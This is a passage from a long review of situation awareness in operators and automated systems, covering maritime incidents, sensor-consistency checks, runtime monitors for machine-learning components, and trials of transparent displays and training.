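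What people were unaware of may matter more to designers. Twelve of the 18 errors on the Norwegian vessels, including all four comprehension errors, concerned the state of the vessel's own equipment, such as its steering mode. One of those crews was using dynamic positioning, in which a computer controls the propellers and thrusters to hold a vessel in place. They had excluded a faulty propeller unit from the system but planned to operate it by hand as a backup. When the vessel began to drift, they operated it with the automation still running. The computer did not allow for the extra force, and the vessel swung into the installation.

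The level of an error does not determine its remedy. A brighter display can help someone notice a setting, but so can a checklist. Sandhåland and colleagues thought that crews might have avoided three of the failures to monitor by using the existing checklists before they came within 500 metres of the installation. They linked all four comprehension errors to insufficient training.

### What gets into a report

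People may leave embarrassing errors out of a voluntary reporting scheme, and they cannot report errors they never discovered. Doctors sent 82.5% of the anaesthesia reports and nurses 14%, so the set mostly reflects what doctors noticed and thought worth describing. Staff removed identifying details, blaming language and anything that seemed unimportant before publishing a report. The anonymity protects the people involved, but it meant the experts could not ask an anaesthetist whether he had seen the ampoule.

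The Norwegian reports were not anonymous in this way, but they had other weaknesses. Shipping companies wrote 14 of the 28 reports and the companies operating offshore wrote another ten, so most came from organisations with an interest in the findings. The reports ranged from 4 to 63 pages, and only seven explained how the investigators had reached their conclusions. Sandhåland and colleagues thought organisational causes were probably under-represented, because some reports covered little before the final phase.

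Everyone who writes or codes such a report knows how the incident ended, so their judgements are open to hindsight bias. Sandhåland and colleagues describe the officers' assessment of the situation as inadequate "as judged by the subsequent collisions" or by serious breaches of safety barriers. This is the circular reasoning that Flach and Dekker criticised. The autopilot cases avoid this problem because the evidence of a false belief does not depend on the collision, but some cases lack such evidence.

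Interviews can bring out causes that incident reports miss. Sneddon's team also interviewed 17 people in the drilling industry, who thought that isolation from events at home reduced awareness most, followed by fatigue and stress. An incident report is unlikely to record that a driller was worrying about a sick child. These are opinions, not measurements, but they suggest that a "failure to monitor" often needs further explanation.

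### Operators who recovered

*Characteristics of Dynamic Positioning Operators' Situation Awareness and Decision Making* (Øvergård, Sorensen and colleagues, 2014) covers near misses, which collections of accident reports leave out. The researchers interviewed 13 experienced dynamic positioning operators, recruited through a training centre, maritime colleges, and drilling and shipping companies. They asked each operator for two critical incidents, meaning unplanned, non-routine events in which an accident was avoidable. The operator had to have been on board and actively involved. Two operators could recall only one, which left 24 incidents, and the operators had prevented an accident in all of them.

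Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers used it to build a timeline of the incident and judged what the operator had known before the situation became critical:

| What the operator knew | Incidents (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Identified the event that started the trouble | 10 |
| Realised that there was a problem | 19 |
| Expected a critical incident | 5 |

The initial events included bad weather, power failures and human error. In nine incidents, the operator realised that something was wrong without having identified the initial event. Øvergård and colleagues treated identifying the event as Level 1 and realising that something was wrong as Level 2. They suggested that people may not always build awareness in the order of Endsley's levels.

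This conclusion depends on a doubtful classification. An operator who sees the vessel moving off position has perceived something important, even if he does not know that a sensor has failed. Working out why it is moving is diagnosis, which belongs at least partly to Level 2. Øvergård and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have perceived such a deviation and understood from it that they had a problem. If so, the nine incidents are compatible with Endsley's model.

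In five incidents, the operator did not realise there was a problem until the situation became critical, but still prevented an accident. Operators followed set procedures in 18 of the 24 incidents, often by taking manual control. In three others, they found a more efficient response within the procedures, and in the remaining three they deliberately broke the procedures. An operator who knows what to do when the vessel drifts can often save it before finding out why it is drifting. A good procedure can therefore compensate for incomplete awareness, at least when the same response works for several causes.

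Øvergård and colleagues caution that they cannot draw causal conclusions from interviews about past events. The operators already knew what had gone wrong when they reconstructed what they had known during the incident, and volunteers may prefer to describe narrow escapes they handled well. The sample also included no failed recoveries, so the researchers could not test whether better-informed operators were more likely to succeed.

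One of the two offshore studies covers collisions, and the other covers incidents that ended safely. Sandhåland and colleagues found an awareness error in 18 of 23 collisions (78%). In the incidents that ended safely, the operator had not expected trouble in 19 of 24 (79%). The collision reports alone therefore cannot show that poor awareness set those crews apart. Nor do the similar percentages show that awareness made no difference, because they measure different things, and predicting a sudden power failure is harder than checking the steering mode. A proper test would apply the same rules to collisions and recoveries on similar vessels, with coders who read each account only up to the moment before its ending.

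## The machine's own awareness: estimating its state, limits and risk

If its position sensors are wrong, a dynamic positioning computer can push a vessel off station while the display shows the vessel in the right place. The operator is more likely to find out in time if the computer can detect errors in its own data.

When engineers call a machine aware, they usually mean that its software estimates the state of the machine and its surroundings, detects when that estimate is unreliable, and predicts what could go wrong. These tasks partly match Endsley's three levels. In the tank example, combining sensor readings into a level of 78% resembles perception. A rule that fast fill continues past the trip point partly corresponds to comprehension, and calculating that three minutes remain is projection. An engineer can score each result against the true state, as researchers score an operator's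 answers.

The comparison with human awareness fails in several ways. People miss things because their attention is limited. Software can read every sensor several times a second, but it has no data on anything its designers left out. An operator might smell burning insulation in a plant that has no smoke detector. Software can also calculate the time to a trip without representing why a trip matters, so an accurate projection is weaker evidence of understanding than it would be in a person. Endsley's definition has no separate level for detecting that an estimate is unreliable. The nearest human equivalent is well-founded confidence, which researchers measure separately from awareness.

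Investigators have an advantage with machines because they can read what the software logged. If it recorded a level of 70%, they do not have to infer from the accident that the machine had the wrong value.

### Checking meters against each other

The state estimators that power companies use commonly rely on weighted least squares, a method that *Differentially Private Communication of Measurement Anomalies in the Smart Grid* (2024) describes in a review of ways to detect bad data. The software looks for the state that best fits all the readings, giving more weight to the precise ones. It does this by minimising:

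J = sum of (reading − estimated value)² / σ²

When several meters measure the same flow, the best estimate is the average of their readings, each weighted by 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of that meter's random error. A residual is the difference between a reading and its estimated value.

Suppose three meters on one pipe read 100, 102 and 130, each with a standard deviation of 2. The estimate is 110.7, and the residuals are −10.7, −8.7 and 19.3:

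J = (10.7² + 8.7² + 19.3²) / 2² ≈ 141

If the meters had only their usual random errors, J would follow a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of readings minus the number of unknowns, here 3 − 1 = 2. J would then exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time, so a value of 141 means something is almost certainly wrong.

To find the bad reading, the software divides each residual by its expected standard deviation. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) uses a threshold of 3 for the size of these normalised residuals. In the example, their sizes are 6.5, 5.3 and 11.8. Even the two good meters exceed the threshold, because the bad reading has pulled the estimate away from theirs. The software should therefore discard only the worst reading and estimate again, repeating this until the data pass, as *Linear State Estimation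 and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) recommends.

| Readings | Estimate | J | 95% threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 102, 130 | 110.7 | 141 | 5.99 | Rejected, with 130 the most suspect |
| 100, 102 | 101 | 0.5 | 3.84 | Accepted |
| 100, 130 | 115 | 112.5 | 3.84 | Rejected, but either could be wrong |
| 130 | 130 | 0 | None | No test possible |

Software can detect a disagreement between two meters but cannot determine which one is wrong, and with only one meter it cannot detect even a large error. A plant that saves money by removing a seemingly redundant meter may get the same estimate on most days but lose the ability to detect when that estimate is wrong.

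The test also depends on the stated precision of the meters. If the third meter had a standard deviation of 20, the estimate would be 101.1 and J only 2.6, so all three readings would pass. An engineer who enters the wrong precision can make the software accept bad data or reject good data. Even with the right precision, a 95% threshold rejects good data one time in twenty. If the estimator ran every five minutes, it would raise about 14 false alarms a day.

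In a real grid, meters measure different quantities in different places, and the software relates the readings through equations that model the network. A mismatch can therefore come from an error in the model, as it did before the 2003 blackout.

Static estimators use only the latest measurements, but tracking methods such as the Kalman filter also use earlier ones. They predict the next state from the previous one and correct the prediction with new readings. Nousias and colleagues describe their use in locating vehicles. In the tank example, the gauge sticks at 70% while the level calculated from the flow meters rises by 16 percentage points. If the standard deviations are 1 point for the gauge and 2 for the calculated level, random error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The discrepancy is about seven times that, so the software can report a conflict without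 a second level gauge. The same calculation could expose the slow leak that a good controller hides, because more liquid would flow in than out while the level stayed constant.

### Staying inside the design conditions

An estimate can be consistent even when the system is in a situation it was not built for. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed to work in. For an automated car, these might be certain motorways in daylight without heavy snow. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that safety claims apply only inside this domain, so the system has to detect when it is outside it.

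A system that has learned from examples can fail even inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with software that recognises traffic signs for a car sold in Europe. Its domain excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones, and the training data may have contained too few examples of a rare sign for the software to learn it. The software may also have failed to learn another European sign despite having examples of it. A monitor that checked only whether the car was in Europe would miss both gaps.

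In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three separate monitors for software that finds a runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits for a normal approach. The second compares an image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. The third checks whether values inside the neural network resemble those it produced when it found runways correctly.

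Even applying a design domain to their data was hard. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images met the position and angle limits, so the researchers removed the rest. The domain also required clear daylight, but the first monitor, which checks position, could not check this because the data contained no weather information. For testing, the researchers added fog, blur, noise and other defects to images without changing the recorded position. The position monitor cannot detect any of these defects, so it would miss a useless picture of the runway if the aircraft were in the right position.

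Dario and colleagues judge a monitor by the share of dangerous images it rejects, the share it lets through, and the share of safe images it rejects. The last figure matters because a monitor that rejected every image would catch every dangerous one but make the landing system useless.

Examining a network's internal features comes closest to checking what the machine "understands". According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes between monitoring a system's inputs, its outputs and its representation of the situation. A network may give a confident answer to a normal-looking image without having detected the features that normally support that answer. The paper proposes discarding such answers. This is a reasonable response to confident errors, but it relies on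 researchers having correctly identified the features that matter.

A monitor should also respond before the system reaches its limits. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes systems that detect an approaching limit and reduce what the vehicle does, for example by slowing down, before normal operation becomes unsafe. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), engineers need evidence that an automated lorry classifies the weather correctly, recognises when the weather is outside its limits, and then carries out a manoeuvre to minimise risk. The paper suggests tracking how often the lorry misses snowfall, because it won't start the manoeuvre if it doesn't detect the snow.

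### Dynamic risk management

Designers traditionally set safety limits in advance, assuming the worst conditions. A car might always keep the gap it would need on a wet road, even when the road is dry. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) propose that machines should do part of the risk assessment during operation, adjusting their behaviour to the current risk and their own current abilities as a careful driver does.

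In the proposal, the machine monitors, analyses, plans and acts in a repeating loop. During analysis, it first assesses its capability, which is what it can still do safely given its health, the weather and the services it receives from other machines. It also assesses risk, which covers how dangerous the present situation is and how it could develop. The machine then changes its limits or its plan. For example, vehicles driving in a close convoy can increase the distance between them if their cameras become less reliable.

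Schneider and colleagues use conditional safety certificates to assess capability. Their example is a baler that can control the speed and steering of the tractor towing it. A different company may have made the tractor, and the baler's engineers cannot know in advance how reliable the tractor's functions will be. They therefore write several guarantees, each with conditions that the tractor and any extra sensors must meet. When a farmer connects the machines, the tractor and sensors send the baler their own guarantees. The baler then checks which conditions are met and sets a suitable maximum speed.

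One approach to risk assessment uses a Bayesian network, a model that combines the probabilities of related events. Its inputs can include the road layout, the lighting and the behaviour of other road users. These conditions matter because a fault that is dangerous near a crossing may be tolerable on an empty road. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) demonstrates a related idea in simulated automated parking, using a Bayesian network to continuously update a confidence score based on the weather, road type and speed.

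This approach is closer to projection than a simple limit check is, because it considers what could happen next. But Schneider and colleagues present it as a vision with some working components. The certificates can rely on established safety engineering. The risk models may use machine learning, and it is still unclear whether engineers can find equally effective safety measures for them. Schneider and colleagues would keep a simpler protective system as a last line of defence.

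That last line is essential because the approach mainly aims to improve performance. Suppose a car with fixed limits always keeps a 60-metre gap, while an adaptive car shortens it to 40 metres on dry roads. If the adaptive car's rain sensor fails on a wet road, it may keep the shorter gap just when it needs the longer one. The fixed gap is longer than necessary on most days, but it still works when the software misjudges the weather.

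### How well monitors predict trouble

In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor on simulated drone flights among obstacles. The monitor tracked the heading commands from the drone's obstacle-avoidance software. It used a neural network trained to reproduce the patterns of normal flight, so a large error in reproducing new commands suggested that the drone was behaving erratically. Three people had labelled each test flight as safe or unsafe.

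| Result | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights flagged | 13 of 25 (52%) | 120 of 138 (87%) |
| Safe flights flagged | 17 of 164 (10%) | 42 of 404 (10%) |
| Average time from first warning to coming within 1 metre of an obstacle | 50.2 seconds | 42.4 seconds |

The average warning time is much longer than the five or seven seconds that drivers had in the takeover experiment described earlier, so a remote pilot might have time to look at the display, understand the problem and choose a response. But an average does not show how many warnings came too late, and the monitor gave no warning on almost half of the unsafe flights in the first set.

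Better detection of hesitation would not fix this. In 9 of the 25 unsafe flights in the first set and 15 of the 138 in the second, the drones flew steadily into danger, and the people labelling the flights saw no significant hesitation.

The false alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary use, because the researchers had generated flights that were difficult for the drone. Suppose only one flight in 1,000 is unsafe, and the monitor keeps its better detection rate of 87% and its false-alarm rate of 10.4%. In 100,000 flights, it would flag 87 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 10,400 safe ones. Only about one flagged flight in 120 would be unsafe, so a pilot would soon have good reason to doubt the warnings.

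Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied whether acting on an alarm helps. They used simulated robot arms controlled by neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They saved the simulation's state at many points, then returned to each one and tried different responses to see what happened if the robot continued or tried to recover.

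One monitor raised an alarm when the robot arm had not moved far for some time. In the main test with one of the robot controllers, it flagged 87.9% of failures and 7.25% of successful attempts. But the alarms on failures came at step 133 of 220 on average. Even with a scripted recovery move, only 33 of the 66 failed attempts had any step at which recovery met the researchers' 50% criterion, and the median last such step was 64. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues more generally that detecting a fault without responding in time shows that a system can diagnose faults, but not that it can protect against them.

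Stopping the robot and starting again can still save time, so Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms would cancel that benefit. In simplified form:

break-even false-alarm rate = (failures / successes) × saving per failure / cost per false alarm

There were 0.159 failures for every success. They measured costs in resets, with one reset costing as much as ten typical successful attempts. Stopping early saved an average of 0.079 resets per failure after allowing for missed failures, and a false alarm cost 1.24:

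0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24 ≈ 1.0%

The actual false-alarm rate was seven times higher, so using the monitor was worse than ignoring it. Even a detector that identified every failure immediately would have been worth using only if its false-alarm rate were about 3% or lower.

The calculation includes only time and resets, so such monitors may still be useful for safety. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the break-even rate would rise to about 11%, and the same monitor would be worth using. If a failure could injure someone, a much higher rate of false alarms might be acceptable, provided that people kept responding to the alarms.

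### When the operator and the machine share an error

These checks work best when sensors fail independently. If two of the three flow meters in the earlier example had the same calibration fault, the three readings might be 100, 130 and 132 while the true flow was still about 101. The test would correctly find a conflict, but it would discard the accurate meter because its reading is furthest from the average. The other two agree closely, so the software would accept an estimate of 131. If all three meters had the fault, the test would not detect it.

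*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that redundant components protect less well when the same factors affect them all, a problem engineers call common-mode error. An operator also adds little protection if their only information comes from the same sensors as the machine.

On 10 June 1995, for example, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, it was about 17 miles from where the watch officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

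About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna had separated far enough for the receiver to lose the satellites. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from a starting point, speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current. The NTSB found that nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the change, so it stopped correcting for the wind and sea that were pushing the ship to the west-south-west.

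Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* explains that the autopilot, the map on the radar display and the officers' paper chart all received the same false position. An officer who checked the chart against the radar map would therefore have found that they agreed. The ship also had an independent check in Loran, a navigation system that used radio signals from land. Immediately after the grounding, the master noticed that Loran disagreed with the GPS.

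The crew had set the autopilot's alarm to sound if two position estimates differed by more than 200 metres. Such an alarm cannot reveal drift if both estimates come from speed and heading, because neither accounts for the wind. The equipment designers had chosen a cryptic code, "SOL", short for "solution", to warn officers that the receiver had no valid satellite position. The NTSB also found that the industry's data standard had no identifier for dead reckoning in this kind of receiver, so the autopilot had no standard way to detect the change of mode.

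Marine Link's *Pilotage Concerns Raised After Near Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024) describes a more recent case, in which the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres of grounding in 2022. One of its three GPS units had begun to give false positions, probably because of an antenna fault, and neither the pilot nor the crew knew. Comparing the positions from all three units can show which one is wrong, but a person or an automated system has to make the comparison.

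### False data from an attacker

*Moving-Horizon State Estimation for Power Networks and Synchronous Generators* (2022) lists cyberattacks, communication problems and sensor faults as causes of large measurement errors. The software may treat all three alike at first, but the errors an attacker introduces need not be random. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) notes that residual tests rely on bad readings leaving large residuals. Coordinated false data can pass these consistency tests.

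Satellite navigation has a similar weakness. Jamming blocks the signal, and the receiver can report the loss. Spoofing supplies a false position, which Nousias and colleagues say may be kilometres from the true one. An operator who sees only that position may have no reason to suspect it, so an independent measurement is useful against attacks as well as faults.

Awareness of an attack also depends on people who may not be in the control room. Onwubiko (2022), in *CyberOps*, argues that separate security teams can each lack an overall view of the organisation's risk, and recommends a security centre that covers the whole organisation. In a power station or factory, that centre should be able to tell operators quickly which readings may be false. A security analyst may notice that someone has tampered with a valve's controller without knowing what the valve does, while the operator who does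 know still trusts its reported position.

### What tests leave out, and what operators need to know

Tests of a monitor measure how well it handles the faults that researchers tried. If it detects all of 100 randomly chosen faults of one kind, its true detection rate for that kind is probably at least 97%. The result doesn't apply to kinds of fault that nobody tested. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that engineers cannot list every possible driving situation and recommends covering all the essential ones. That is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which situations are essential.

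A monitor can also score well on a test for the wrong reason. All 262 failures in the robot-arm study were attempts that ran out of time, so a measure that counted only how long an attempt had lasted separated failures from successes perfectly. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues limited the comparison to an early part of each attempt, the score for the lack-of-movement monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where guessing would give 0.5. A plant manager who saw only the higher figure would greatly overestimate how much warning the monitor could give.

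Monitors often pass the problems they find to a person. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey with 34 respondents, asked how developers handled errors in their systems' behaviour. Notifying a human operator was the most common answer (30%), followed by handing over control (20%). The warning must then restore enough of the operator's awareness for a useful response. Schneider and colleagues note that it is often doubtful whether a warning can do this in cars, because current sensors may not reach far enough ahead to give drivers the time they need.

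*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify, for every condition a machine monitors, the assumption being checked, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who must resolve the problem. Operators need to know which value is doubtful, how long it has been doubtful, what the machine is using instead and how long they have to act, but they do not need the full specification on a screen.

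On the Royal Majesty, the message "No satellite position for 6 hours; estimated from speed and heading; not corrected for wind" would have been far more useful than "SOL". The display could also have shown the growing uncertainty, since a sideways drift of half a mile an hour adds up to 12 miles in a day and a single dot on the map implies too much precision. For the stuck tank gauge, the display should show both the measured level of 70% and the calculated level of 86%, flag the conflict, and warn that the plant may be close to tripping. Showing their average of 78% would hide the conflict and could be 8 points too high or too low.

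*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists stale data, wrong thresholds, gaps in coverage, interruptions and too many alerts among the ways monitors fail. A display that shows the time of the last successful check, and changes visibly when the next one is overdue, would let an operator tell a healthy system from an unmonitored one. FirstEnergy's operators could not do this in 2003.

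## Trials of remedies: displays, explanations and training, including for AI

Adding the time of the last successful check to FirstEnergy's screens would have cost very little. Most remedies for poor awareness cost more money, take more of the operator's attention or give up some automation, so it matters whether they work. Researchers have redesigned displays, added explanations to automated systems, handed some of the work back to operators and trained operators in simulators.

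### Displays built around goals and physical limits

Many control-room screens follow the layout of the plant, with separate pages for the tank, valves and pumps. The operator has to collect the facts for a decision from several pages and hold them in working memory. A display organised around goals shows those facts together. Its designers use goal-directed task analysis to identify the operator's decisions, then design the display around them. Tom's main page would show the level, the valve mode and the minutes left before the trip, and he could call up the temperature of Ruth's pump on another page.

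The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which is mainly about military operations, recommends a separate display for each role, with filters that let one person call up what a colleague sees and what it means for the colleague's work. With such a filter, Tom could have seen the valve mode on Ruth's screen, though he would have needed a reason to switch the filter on.

*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis by Koen van de Merwe, follows this method from analysis to trial. Van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know to avoid collisions. Five navigators then helped develop displays for people who supervise a ship that steers itself. In a controlled experiment with 34 navigators, how much the display showed of the system's reasoning affected their awareness and task performance, but not their workload.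 Because the experiment varied how much the display showed, it cannot establish whether organising a display by goals helps in itself.

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed a different approach, ecological interface design, in which the display shows the physical laws that the process has to obey. Liquid cannot appear in the tank or vanish from it, so:

change in level = inflow − outflow

Suppose the meters show an inflow of 4 percentage points a minute and an outflow of 1, so the level should rise by 3 points a minute. If the gauge shows a rise of only 1, either 2 points a minute are leaking or one of the instruments is wrong. A display could draw the expected and measured levels as two lines, so the operator would see them separate without having to suspect a leak first. However, this approach needs enough sensors and a known law, and there is no equation a driver could use to predict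 what a pedestrian will do next.

Alarms can also be based on the operator's goal. An alarm fixed at 80% gives Tom 5 minutes before the trip at the normal filling rate but only 2.5 minutes in fast fill. An alarm that sounds when 5 minutes remain would come at 80% in normal filling and at 70% in fast fill. However, the calculated time depends on the filling rate, which is noisier than the level. If the software calculates the rate over 15 seconds and the gauge briefly reads 1 point too high, the apparent rate rises by 4 points a minute. At 74% in normal filling, that would cut the calculated time from 8 minutes to under 3 and set off a false alarm. Averaging over a longer period would prevent this but delay real alarms.

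### Showing what the automation is doing

Transparency applies the same idea to the automation. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, describes a transparent system as one that shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Tom's screen might read: "Fast fill, to be ready for the 10:30 delivery. No automatic stop. Trip in 5 minutes." These elements roughly match Endsley's three levels.

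van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent automation. Nine measured awareness. Some of these found that transparency improved it and others found no difference. Workload rose in only two of the 17, in one of them apparently because people had more text to read. In several experiments, people became better at telling the automation's correct proposals from its wrong ones, although one found that they took longer to respond.

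Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that transparency is promising when people respond to proposals or supervise automation, but noted that 12 of the experiments used people who were not experts in the job, and that the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176. A review that sorts results into better, worse and no difference counts a small experiment as much as a large one. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, instead pooled the effects on task performance from ten studies, and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, since it could help in some tasks and hinder in others.

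*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* reports one of the favourable results. Participants managed several unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent. They did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent was wrong in three of every eight because of outside information such as the commander's intent. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

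Someone who accepted everything this agent proposed would have been right in only 62.5% of missions, so checking its reasons was worth the effort. If a plant's controller is wrong once in a thousand decisions, an operator can be right 99.9% of the time without checking, and may soon stop reading the reasons. Higher trust is also a benefit only when the automation is reliable enough to justify it, though the better performance here suggests that participants were not just accepting more of the agent's proposals.

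#### When transparency did not help

Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, the process-control researchers who doubt that models based on levels of automation can predict much, tested transparency in more realistic conditions. Their 2019 paper, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, describes three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of controllers, interlocks and other small automatic systems whose influence on the plant is otherwise hidden. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that these displays led to faster responses, better detection of deviations and lower ratings of task complexity. Ratings of awareness rose only in the second experiment, when a voice told the crew what equipment had failed and why.

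In the third experiment, automation carried out the procedures for the whole plant, and separate screens showed the crew the automation's past and current actions. The screens did not improve awareness or the crew's success in reaching the task's goals. Crews that had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. A plausible reason is that the screens about the automation drew attention away from the screens about the plant. In the earlier experiments, some of the new information appeared beside the component it described, where an operator could read it at a glance.

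A recent trial with pilots gave clearer evidence against transparency. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 24 US Army aviators each completed four simulation sessions that involved doing several tasks at once. Software estimated each pilot's workload and could take over part of the work. The researchers varied whether the display showed the automation's state and reasons, and whether the pilot chose to hand over a task or the software took it.

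Vogl and colleagues had expected the transparent display to reduce pilots' workload, but workload rose (p = 0.002), and pilots became worse at monitoring the systems and handling several tasks. Comprehension and projection were better with the display that revealed less (p = 0.005). Transparency had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.098). The researchers recommend hiding the automation's reasons by default and letting pilots call them up.

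That advice suits a busy cockpit in ordinary conditions but may suit a failure less well, because the pilot must first realise there is something to call up. Four sessions is also a short time to learn a new display, and some of the extra workload might disappear with practice. Still, the trial is a good reason to test a transparent display alongside the rest of the operator's work. In the trial with unmanned vehicles, judging the agent's proposals was a central part of the job, whereas the aviators had to read about the automation while doing other things.

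The kind of information may matter too. Daronnat et al. (2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on people than prescriptive ones. This is consistent with Onnasch and colleagues' argument that advice about what is happening is safer for situational awareness than advice about what to do.

### Keeping the person active, and what it costs

If people lose awareness because they only watch, a designer can give them more to do. Adaptive automation estimates the operator's state from measures such as heart rate, pupil size and task demands, then takes over work or gives it back to try to prevent both boredom and overload. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes the underlying assumption that performance is best at moderate workload.

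The method depends on accurate estimates of the pilot's workload. The models described earlier that predicted awareness from physiological signals did badly for people they had not been trained on. A controller with equally poor estimates would sometimes hand a task back to a pilot who was already overloaded.

In the trial with army aviators, letting the pilot decide when to hand over a task had a larger effect on comprehension than transparency did. Pilots who chose the moment understood the situation better during the handover (p < 0.001), relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking a task they had handed over. Pilots probably think about a task's state when deciding to give it up, which would explain the result. But an overloaded pilot may be too busy to notice the overload and ask for help, and some failures develop too fast for anyone to consent to a handover.

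Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* pooled experiments on adaptive automation published from 2000 to 2025 and reports lower workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. Its inclusion criteria allowed situational awareness to count as a measure of safety, so the safety gain might partly be a gain in awareness scores and cannot show that better awareness made anyone safer.

Keeping people active also gives up some of the benefit of automation. Suppose that a plant fills its tank 1,000 times a year and Tom, who only watches, saves half of the fills in which the controller fails. If he does one fill in ten by hand, he stays in practice and saves 80% of them, but trips the plant once in every 50 fills that he does himself. With these invented figures, the expected number of trips a year is:

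| | Controller fails in 10 fills per 1,000 | Controller fails in 1 fill per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All fills automated | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| One fill in ten by hand | 3.8 | 2.2 |

Practising on the real tank keeps Tom's skills up, but the better the controller is, the more trips this adds. It reduces trips only if the controller is poor. This is a strong argument for letting him practise in a simulator, where a trip does no damage.

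### Training

Training can improve awareness by giving people better mental models and practice in recognising what a combination of readings means. The broadest evidence comes from health care. In *Educational Interventions to Enhance Situation Awareness*, Walshe, Crowley and colleagues (2019) found 39 articles that measured health professionals' awareness objectively after teaching, 31 of which used simulation. They pooled 19 articles that reported trials and found that people taught with simulation had better awareness than people taught in other ways (effect size 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.06).

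If the effect size is in standard deviations, as is usual, and scores follow a bell curve, the average person taught with simulation would score higher than about 73% of the comparison group. The figure would be 57% at the low end of the interval and 86% at the high end, so the benefit could be small or large. The comparison group received other teaching, so the result does not show how much simulation helps compared with no training.

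Only four of the 39 articles tested training specifically for awareness. In the others, awareness was one part of a broader course, so the result is better evidence about simulation as a teaching method than about how to teach awareness. Extra training in non-technical skills, such as teamwork, had an effect of 0.54 that was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The published abstract gives the interval for this effect as 0.18 to 1.26, but the lower limit must be −0.18, because the printed interval excludes zero, which contradicts the p-value, and is not centred on 0.54.

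Familiarity with simulations could also explain part of the advantage. Many objective tests of awareness take place in a simulation, and people who have trained in one know how it works and where to look. Testing in a hospital ward would avoid this problem but would be much harder. The results also come from nurses and doctors, who mostly treat the patient themselves, and may not carry over well to an operator who watches a controller for months before it fails.

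### Whether better awareness improves results

Operators who score well on awareness tests perform only somewhat better on average (the pooled correlation is about 0.26), so a remedy that raises awareness scores may do little for safety. The trials that measured both awareness and performance are the most useful for judging whether that happens.

| Trial | Awareness | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Navigators supervising a ship (van de Merwe's thesis) | Affected by transparency | Affected by transparency |
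| Displays of small automatic systems (Skraaning and Jamieson, two experiments) | Ratings rose in one experiment | Better |
| Displays of automated plant procedures (Skraaning and Jamieson, third experiment) | No difference | No clear benefit, and fewer deviations detected |
| Transparent display for army aviators (Vogl and colleagues) | Worse comprehension and projection | Worse monitoring and multitasking |
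| Agent for unmanned vehicles | Not measured | Better |
| Simulation teaching in health care (Walshe and colleagues) | Better | Not in the pooled result |

Awareness and performance changed in the same direction in the aviators' trial and, on the whole, in the nuclear experiments on small automatic systems, which is some evidence against the objection. But a display can also make a job easier directly. For example, a label beside a valve may help an operator respond faster simply by saving a search. Researchers could check whether the people whose awareness improved most also improved most in performance. In the first nuclear experiment, awareness ratings did not change, although self-ratings are a weak measure and may have missed a real difference.

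These trials measure performance by speed, accuracy and task completion in a simulation. A trial that counted accidents would have to be enormous. Suppose plants trip once a year on average and a new display halves the rate. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 47 plant-years with the display and 47 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For an accident that happens once in 1,000 plant-years, they would need about 47,000 plant-years with the display and 47,000 without it. Engineers who want evidence before they install a display will usually have to rely on simulated failures.

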